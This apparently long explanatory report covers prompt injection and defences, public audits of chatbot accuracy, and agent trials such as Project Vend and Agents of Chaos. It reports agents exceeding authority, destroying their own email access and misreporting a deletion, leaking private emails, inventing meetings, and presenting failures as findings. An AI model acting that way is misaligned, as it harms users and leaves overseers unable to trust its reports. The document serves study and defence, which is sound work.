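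Search assistants are less likely to cite false pages when other information on the topic already exists, though the evidence for this is less clear. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes a Fudan University test in which eight of ten assistants cited posts about an invented technical concept within a week. Of the four that mainly search the English-language web, only one cited the researchers' posts on a question people already discuss, and none cited posts about an invented keyboard. Perplexity linked to the posts about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but repeated none of the planted details.

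Shoppers can lose money to a similar problem. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Risky shops, including sites that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The chatbots recommended the risky shop in 57% of those answers and warned against it in only 9%.

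A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch Germain's page, because the page contains none. The assistant did what its designers intended when it treated the page as information. The airline's simplest protection is to let the agent take fare rules only from the airline's own documents and entry requirements only from a list of government sites. A customer who asks about something else may get no answer, but the agent won't send her to a fake refund office.

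### Separating text and limiting actions

Designers try to keep agents from obeying instructions in untrusted text, and they limit the damage if an agent does obey them. The simplest method is to mark text from outside and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five models, most of them small, on tasks designed to be vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of attacks succeeded. The markers reduced this to about 26%, and explicit warnings to the model reduced it to 14.3%. Two filters built to detect harmful chat messages reduced it only to about 44%. Some models also completed fewer tasks with the markers or warnings.

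*CoER* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent against an attacker that keeps adapting to it. This training cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the agent also completed more tasks safely. But at a 0.2% success rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

A stricter design keeps the raw text away from any model that can act. The airline could have a second model, with no tools, read the doctor's certificate and fill in a form with the patient's name and the dates of illness. Ordinary software would check that the name matches the booking and that the dates are valid, then pass only those fields to the agent. Hostile text could still make the second model enter a wrong date, and a forged certificate would still work, but no sentence from the file could reach the agent. This design suits certificates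 better than long letters of complaint, whose content doesn't fit in a few fields.

The other approach is to restrict the agent's tools in case it obeys hostile text. Zhao and colleagues added a check that used fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or hold it for a person. The decision depended on what the call would do and whether the agent had already read suspect text. The check and a filter on incoming text together stopped all 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex. In ordinary work, the check held or blocked only 9 of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written some of the rules for these particular attacks, and they tested the defence with only one model.

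At the airline, the booking software could limit the agent to the logged-in customer's bookings, so that no attachment could make it expose another passenger's details. The software could also show the customer the actual change and wait for her to confirm it, instead of relying on the agent's description. Her confirmation would protect her from a fake travel agency, but it would not stop a customer who was trying to cheat the airline. To guard against that, the scaffold could hold any refund or voucher for a clerk to check once the agent has read an attachment. If 300 of the 10,000 weekly requests needed this check, at three minutes each, clerks would spend 15 hours a week on them.

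## Audits of the answers the public receives

Wrong answers also reach people when nobody has planted a page or hidden an instruction. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking a live chatbot or search engine questions, as an ordinary user would, and checking the answers. These audits cover the whole product, including its search system and settings, whereas the memory tests described earlier cover only the model. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports, citing Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, that 75% of online adults read AI-written search summaries at least sometimes.

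### News questions put to four assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages between them, put the same 30 news questions to each assistant. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real searches. Some broadcasters added local questions, bringing the total to about 3,000 answers. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

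A team of 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. On each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Problems on the other criteria also had to make a material difference to be significant, but they did not have to involve a false statement. For example, an answer with no usable link could fail even if everything in it was true.

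By this standard, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31%, accuracy problems 20% and missing context 14%, and some answers had more than one of these. In total, 81% of answers had at least one problem, significant or minor.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
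| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants differed mainly in sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster with a claim while linking to another site or to nothing. The wording of the questions may explain part of this. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem falls from 45% to about 34%.

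Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to answer a question about bird flu, and said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

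The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier, so it could compare its own results over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but the two rounds differed. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants, which could hide some of the improvement. The second had fewer questions about developing stories, which could exaggerate it. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with so few answers.

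The broadcasters have a conflict of interest, since they compete with AI assistants for readers, and Canada's CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. But each broadcaster's project team checked the evidence for every problem journalists marked as significant, which should have removed some unfair verdicts. The results are old, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time.

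### Google's AI Overviews

The EBU study left out AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, because Google often did not show one for current news. Oumi, an AI startup, audited them for The New York Times. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's 2026 reprint of the Times article, reports the results of 4,326 searches using the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

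Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%. Together, the two results mean that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. Google's summaries were right more often, but readers were less likely to be able to confirm them by opening the links.

Oumi says its software ran each search in a browser, captured the overview and copied the passages it linked to. Two AI models did the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the overview contained the right answer. HallOumi++, a model Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, then compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages.

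The test for support was much stricter than the test for correctness. An overview counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if another sentence was false, but it counted as ungrounded if any claim lacked support. Individual claims had support 67% of the time. If an overview makes three claims and each has an independent 67% chance of support, all three will have support only 30% of the time. Longer overviews could therefore explain part of the rise in ungrounded answers.

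Oumi's staff checked the two models' verdicts by hand, but only on a small sample. For 25 accurate overviews, they estimated HallOumi's error rates at about 3% or less. A harder problem is that outsiders can't see what text Google gave Gemini. A claim with no support in the linked passage might have support further down the same page, or on a page the overview did not cite. Oumi also sells tools for building models like HallOumi, so it benefits from showing that such checks are necessary.

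Google's spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by at most about 3 percentage points. A 3-point difference is small next to 91% accuracy, but it is a third of the 9% error rate.

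The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA's developers chose questions that at least one model had failed, which makes errors more likely than on ordinary questions. They also designed the test for models without web access. Web access seems to help, since Google's own tests found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without it. The article also notes that nobody compared the overviews with ordinary search results, which can be wrong too. Without that comparison, the audit can't show whether AI Overviews leave people better or worse informed.

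Google sometimes found the right page and still gave the wrong answer. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of members, which included him, but wrote that there was no record of his induction.

### Why the two audits differ so much

It is tempting to set the EBU's 45% against Oumi's 9%, but the two figures measure different things.

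| | EBU and BBC | Oumi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | News, sometimes still changing | Fixed facts with one short answer |
| What had to be accurate | The whole answer | The fact requested |
| Graders | Journalists | Two AI models |
| Answers with accuracy problems | 20% | 9% |
| Answers that failed the full standard | 45% | 61% |

The last row counts answers that failed on any criterion. For the EBU, that means any significant problem, and for Oumi, a wrong answer or at least one unsupported claim. Oumi's result is worse than the EBU's when both counts include sourcing problems.

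The questions probably explain much of the remaining difference in accuracy. The EBU asked questions whose answers can change from one year to the next, such as "Who is the Pope?", while SimpleQA's answers stay fixed. The EBU also graded every statement in an answer, so a long answer had more chances to fail. The two tests covered different products and were more than eight months apart.

### What a 9% error rate means at Google's scale

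The Times article states that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The calculation behind such a figure is

wrong answers = searches × share of searches with an overview × error rate

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If every search produced an AI overview and 9% were wrong, there would be 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of searches produce an overview, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year, or 616 million a day.

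Only the number of searches in Chandler's estimate is well established. The error rate comes from a set of unusually hard questions, and many real searches are just for a website or a shop. If a fifth of searches produced an overview and 1% of those were wrong, the total would be about 27 million a day, less than a twentieth of Chandler's 616 million. Error rates could also exceed 9% on some topics, such as breaking news. The audit supports the claim that Google gives a very large number of wrong answers, but it isn't enough to establish whether the total is closer to 27 million or 616 million a day.

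A better estimate would start from real searches, as *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) did with 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. The overviews were highly relevant to the questions, but only 11% included medical safeguards. A test like SimpleQA can't detect this type of failure, because an answer can state the right fact and still leave out a warning the reader needs.

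### Health questions

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI figures in the editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports doctors' tests of three chatbots newer than those in the EBU study. In July 2026, the doctors put 150 questions about breathing problems to the chatbots through their public websites. A third of the questions described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a doctor within three days, and a third were routine. They asked each question twice, about ten days apart and in separate conversations.

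Two lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled important disagreements. An answer was clinically acceptable only if it was accurate and safe, mentioned every essential warning sign, and recommended care that was urgent enough. A correct explanation of asthma would therefore fail if it told someone in danger to wait.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
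|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies treated as less urgent | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Consistent advice both times | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The first three rows come from the first round of answers. The test included only 50 emergencies, so the percentages in the third row represent 4, 8 and 11 cases. Real patients ask about fewer emergencies, so the overall rate of safety errors would probably be lower in ordinary use, but that doesn't reduce the risk to someone having an emergency. The results may also underrate cautious chatbots, because when one asked for more information, the researchers graded that reply instead of continuing the conversation. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these chatbots may help with some low-risk education but should not decide alone on emergency care, changes of medication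 or oxygen.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health product, had similar trouble with emergencies. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions and varied details such as race, sex and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each of the 960 resulting answers. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

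That 52% failure rate comes from only two conditions. The tool underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. It made no such mistake in a further 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health can fail almost every time on a particular emergency, but not that it misses half of all emergencies. An average over many conditions would hide a failure like the one on asthma.

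Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that an irrelevant detail could stop a safeguard from appearing. When a patient wrote about having thought of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis hotline appeared in all 16 answers, but it appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description.

Some audits use questions that are meant to cause errors. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports that experts rated 49.6% of answers from five chatbots as problematic. The answers dated from February 2025, and Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) explains that the researchers designed the prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The result gives some indication of how chatbots respond to such prompts, but it does not estimate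 how often they mislead ordinary patients.

### The British government's chatbot

GOV.UK Chat is closer to the airline's agent, because it answers only from an organisation's own published guidance. It launched in the British government's app in May 2026, after two pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports an accuracy of 90%, up from 76% in the earliest tests. Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers, and count one as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content. Many of the inaccurate answers address only part of the question.

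The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, about 79 out of 100 such questions get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. The service can't yet transfer a user to a government adviser, but its developers are working on this.

These are the developer's own figures, and a small outside test was less favourable. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by Britain's Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, reports accuracy below 90% on common tax questions asked in May 2026. The test used far fewer questions than the developer's and covered only tax. The chatbot correctly explained when bank interest requires a tax return, but it told a user that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, when the tax can apply as if the owner had sold the house at its market value.

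Another answer linked to the correct guidance but was still misleading. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a winter heating payment, and the chatbot's answer began with "No". The rule depends on total income, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other income would be over the £35,000 limit. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped at the first line would have missed that advice.

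### What an unattended information service has to show

An airline that lets a chatbot answer customers alone should first show that its answers are correct as a whole. Testers should ask what a customer would do after reading the full reply or only its first sentence. "Yes, you can cancel" is a bad answer if a condition three paragraphs later rules out the customer's ticket. The test questions should come from real customers, with a separate set for rare questions where a mistake is expensive.

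The answers also have to be current. When the airline changes a rule, it should remove the old page from the chatbot's sources and repeat every test question whose answer has changed. A single test before launch would not catch an error like the one about the Pope, because the answer was correct until the facts changed.

A chatbot's sources need to be reputable and to support the claims they are cited for. For *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in 2024 and 2026 and requested references each time. The share of high-quality sources rose from 77% to 97%, but the share that fully supported the claims rose only from 80% to 86%.

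An answer that its source supports can still be wrong, since the source may be outdated or false, as with Germain's page about hot dogs. But if an answer lacks support, neither the customer nor the airline can easily tell whether it is correct. The airline can't realistically leave customers to check the links, since the EBU's journalists suggested that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours. The airline should compare each claim with the cited passage before the answer goes out, and send the question to a clerk if the passage doesn't support the claim. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that GOV.UK Chat has a check at this point, and that a partial answer or none is better than a misleading one.

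Finally, the chatbot has to be able to answer "I don't know." The airline should therefore count wrong answers and refusals separately, and include questions that its rulebook doesn't cover, like the one about the cello. If the chatbot invents no rules in answering 300 such questions, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on how often it invents them.

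## Agents at real work, in trials and in usage records

An audit checks answers one at a time, so it can't show what an agent does after three weeks on the job, when it has made promises to some customers and lost track of others. To study this, researchers have given agents real work and observed the results. AI companies also keep records of what their customers' agents do, and developers have reported in surveys how much they let their agents do alone.

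### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Its customers were Anthropic employees, and it dealt with them over Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, instructed the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People at Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

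Anthropic judged the result itself, but a favorable verdict would have been hard to justify because the shop lost money. The steepest loss came when employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then bought many of them and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

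The agent repeated some mistakes after customers had pointed them out. One employee questioned a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A short test would have ended after the agent's sensible reply, before it went back to offering discounts.

The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent kept notes. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team, which never took place, where it was told that it was all an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal, and Anthropic doesn't know what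 triggered the episode. An airline agent should therefore start each request as a new conversation, which would probably make it less prone to this kind of drift.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, in the same job. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so it needed a person for every purchase. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

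According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple requirement that the agent check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. The quoted prices went up and the delivery times got longer, but both were more realistic.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped much less. This "CEO" cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. In one message, it gave the quarter's revenue as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic says both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so the manager was a weak check on the first agent.

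It is hard to know what else to credit for the profits, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Employees had also found other ways to cause trouble. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered a colleague a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. It also announced that an employee had become the real CEO, based on a vote nobody had shown any evidence of. A person stepped in each time, and people also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, so the improved accounts depended partly on human help.

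Anthropic then handed the agent to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the company did not control the customers. Reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### From a fridge to a street shop

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street with another Claude agent, Luna, as its manager. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's office, Luna could spend money directly.

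People still did a good deal for the agent. Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It also formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, even if the agent makes a bad decision. The agent failed to schedule anyone for opening day and got one of the workers to come in at the last minute. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that someone first had to remind the agent of its own policy, which it had forgotten.

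The shop lost about $13,000 soon after it opened, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. In September, Slashdot carried a visitor's account that described the shop as having no customers and still losing money. These losses are weak evidence about the agent, because Andon Labs never expected a profit, rent alone costs about $250 a day, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The scheduling error and the forgotten policy are more informative, because scheduling and remembering policies are basic parts of a manager's job and have little to do with the rent.

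### Two weeks of attempts to break six agents

Most of the people who tricked the shopkeeper did it for fun and snacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher trial, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same assistant software as in the LivePI tests. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. The researchers made up the tasks as they went and judged the results themselves, often by comparing an agent's report with the actual state of its files or mailbox.

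In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret. She later asked it to delete the email about the password, but the agent had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The reset cut the agent off from its own email, which the owner had to set up again by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The agent asked for confirmation before a drastic step, as designers usually want, but it asked the researcher instead of its owner.

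The same agent also gave private information to someone who had no right to it. Another researcher told it he was short of time and asked for a table of recent emails. It sent him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. A different agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email but sent the number, along with bank details, when the researcher asked for the whole email. A limit on whose emails the agent could open for each person would have helped, but a rule against giving out such numbers would not have, since the agent was already refusing direct requests.

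The paper also describes five cases in which agents resisted attacks, including one where an agent refused to help send email under a false identity. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that certain failures can happen, which a single example is enough to establish. They did not try to estimate how often the agents failed.

The agents acted less independently than the trial's setup suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, setting up email took a lot of human help, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even an agent told to act alone usually came back for more detailed instructions. The trial is therefore better evidence about agents that take messages from strangers than about agents that work alone for days. The airline's agent also takes messages from strangers, but no sensible airline would give it unrestricted control of a computer.

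### Work graded by the people who normally do it

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own work, with nobody trying to trick them. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 test, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch graded their output against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

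In November, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a company using that index to choose between them would have missed the 17-point gap.

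When an agent scores 82%, much less than 82% of its work may be ready to use. If a task has 20 requirements and the agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it meets all of them about 36% of the time. In practice a person has to find and fix the faults, and nobody does this when the agent runs unattended.

The errors can be hard to spot. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the finished report would have had little reason to doubt it. Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent approve its own results.

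No model passed any task, but Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping the tasks that models can do makes them look less useful than they are. The results are better evidence about open-ended research work than about routine requests such as changing a flight.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a larger test, the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People at the Center for AI Safety compared each result with a paid professional's version. Claude Fable 5 produced work at least as good on 16.1% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent about eight months earlier. The researchers also had AI models judge the work,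 and these gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. To catch one of GPT-5.5's faked architectural images, a judge had to open the 3D model and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

### What Anthropic's records contain

Each of these trials followed only a few agents. Anthropic can observe many more because the software that other companies build on its models sends requests through its servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from this traffic. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude label each call instead of reading the data themselves.

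By Claude's labels, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That leaves 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, with no sign of a person. The true share is probably higher. When researchers checked Claude's labels on data they could read, the labels saying nobody was involved were nearly always right, but those saying a person was involved were sometimes wrong. For example, a conversation can contain a customer's message without that customer steering the agent. The 27% could also be too high, because a company may have staff review the output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

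About 8,000 of the calls were irreversible. The published percentages don't establish how many of those had no person involved, which is the important number for unattended use. It could be anywhere from none to all of them.

The 0.8% is also misleading about whole jobs, because the sample counts single calls and so gives more weight to jobs with many steps. If a coding agent edits files 124 times and then emails a customer in each job, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every job ends with an action that can't be undone. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where long runs of file edits are normal. The airline's agent needs only a few look-ups before it pays a refund, so its share of irreversible calls would be much higher.

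Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests. Some calls placed financial trades that may never have gone through, and Anthropic believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. The records also cover only one company's models.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step of a long task is tedious. Experienced users also tend to supervise less closely, and they probably bring more of the complex tasks.

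### How long agents run, and who stops them

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. It measured each stretch of work from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users was doubling and the new users brought different work.

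Anthropic, which sells more of its product when users let agents run longer, concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and acknowledges that METR counts human working time, not the agent's own. But 50% is a very low success rate for work that nobody checks. Under the half-life model, an agent that completes half of five-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. Users who keep their agents on short runs may be judging them about right.

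As users gained experience, they gave the agent more freedom but also stepped in more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of stretches to about 9%. This looks like a move from approving each step to watching the work, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The figures predate Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, so sessions without manual approval are probably more common now. (How carefully people read permission prompts is a separate question, which experiments have tested.)

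The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions).

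An agent that asks when it is unsure is safer than one that guesses, but the count doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. Someone also has to be there to answer, and the session records cover only interactive use, where a user is present at least some of the time. If the airline's agent stops at 3 a.m. to ask which of two refund rules applies, it will wait until the office opens unless the airline has arranged for someone to reply.

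A later Anthropic study builds on this work with about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. It mainly examines whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work.

### What builders and companies report

The people who build agents know about safeguards that a model company can't see. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 responses that concerned agents in live use or in a pilot.

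Most builders limited how much their agents did without human involvement. Of the 60 who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated copy of the system with strict automatic checks on the results.

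Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Some agents could read a live system but not change it, so an agent investigating a fault would write a report for an engineer. Others worked on a separate copy, and their changes had to pass fixed checks before they reached the live system. Some agents had only the permissions of the employee using them. About half of the systems served the company's own staff, who could catch errors more easily than customers.

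These findings help explain how models can do useful work despite being unreliable, but they don't show what is typical. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events, and companies with embarrassing failures had good reason to decline an interview. The sample also leans towards deployments that succeeded. With 60 answers, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way even if the sample had been random. The researchers present the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

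A more recent survey asked companies about agents that change live software. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's results for July and August 2026. The table covers companies that deploy autonomous agents.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among final purchasing decision-makers only | 88% | 61% |
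| Expect to keep human review | 20% | 42% |

The first row counts both companies that already let automatic tests alone approve a change and companies that plan to within a year. In August, 32% already did so, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were working towards it. Many of the companies behind the drop from 75% to 56% may therefore only have changed their plans, rather than stopped letting tests alone approve changes.

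Of the 140 respondents in August's survey, 16% worked for companies without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The two surveys questioned separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. August's group included more people with the final say on purchases, but that doesn't explain the drop, which also appears among those people alone. A change this large within a month still seems more likely to come at least partly from who happened to answer than from a sudden change of policy across the industry.

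In the same survey, 61% of the companies that test agents before release said that, within the previous year, at least one agent or language model feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This is a share of companies, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. A company with one bad answer in a million counts the same as a company with one in ten, and large companies have more chances to fail. But the result does show that passing internal tests is often not enough to prevent failures that customers notice.

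### Why none of these figures is a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and of these sources, only Epoch's tests have both numbers. Shapira and colleagues found at least ten serious security breaches, but they didn't count attempts, and they chose requests meant to cause trouble. Anthropic counted almost a million tool calls but didn't record whether each was correct. Epoch's tests covered a small set of research tasks, which are very different from handling an airline's refunds, and people reviewed every result.

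Trials are most useful to the airline as a source of test cases. Its testers can have a customer ask for somebody else's booking details, press for a discount ten times in a row, or claim that a supervisor has already agreed. They can then check whether the database matches what the agent reported. Usage records are more useful for deciding what to log, such as whether a person saw each refund before it went out.

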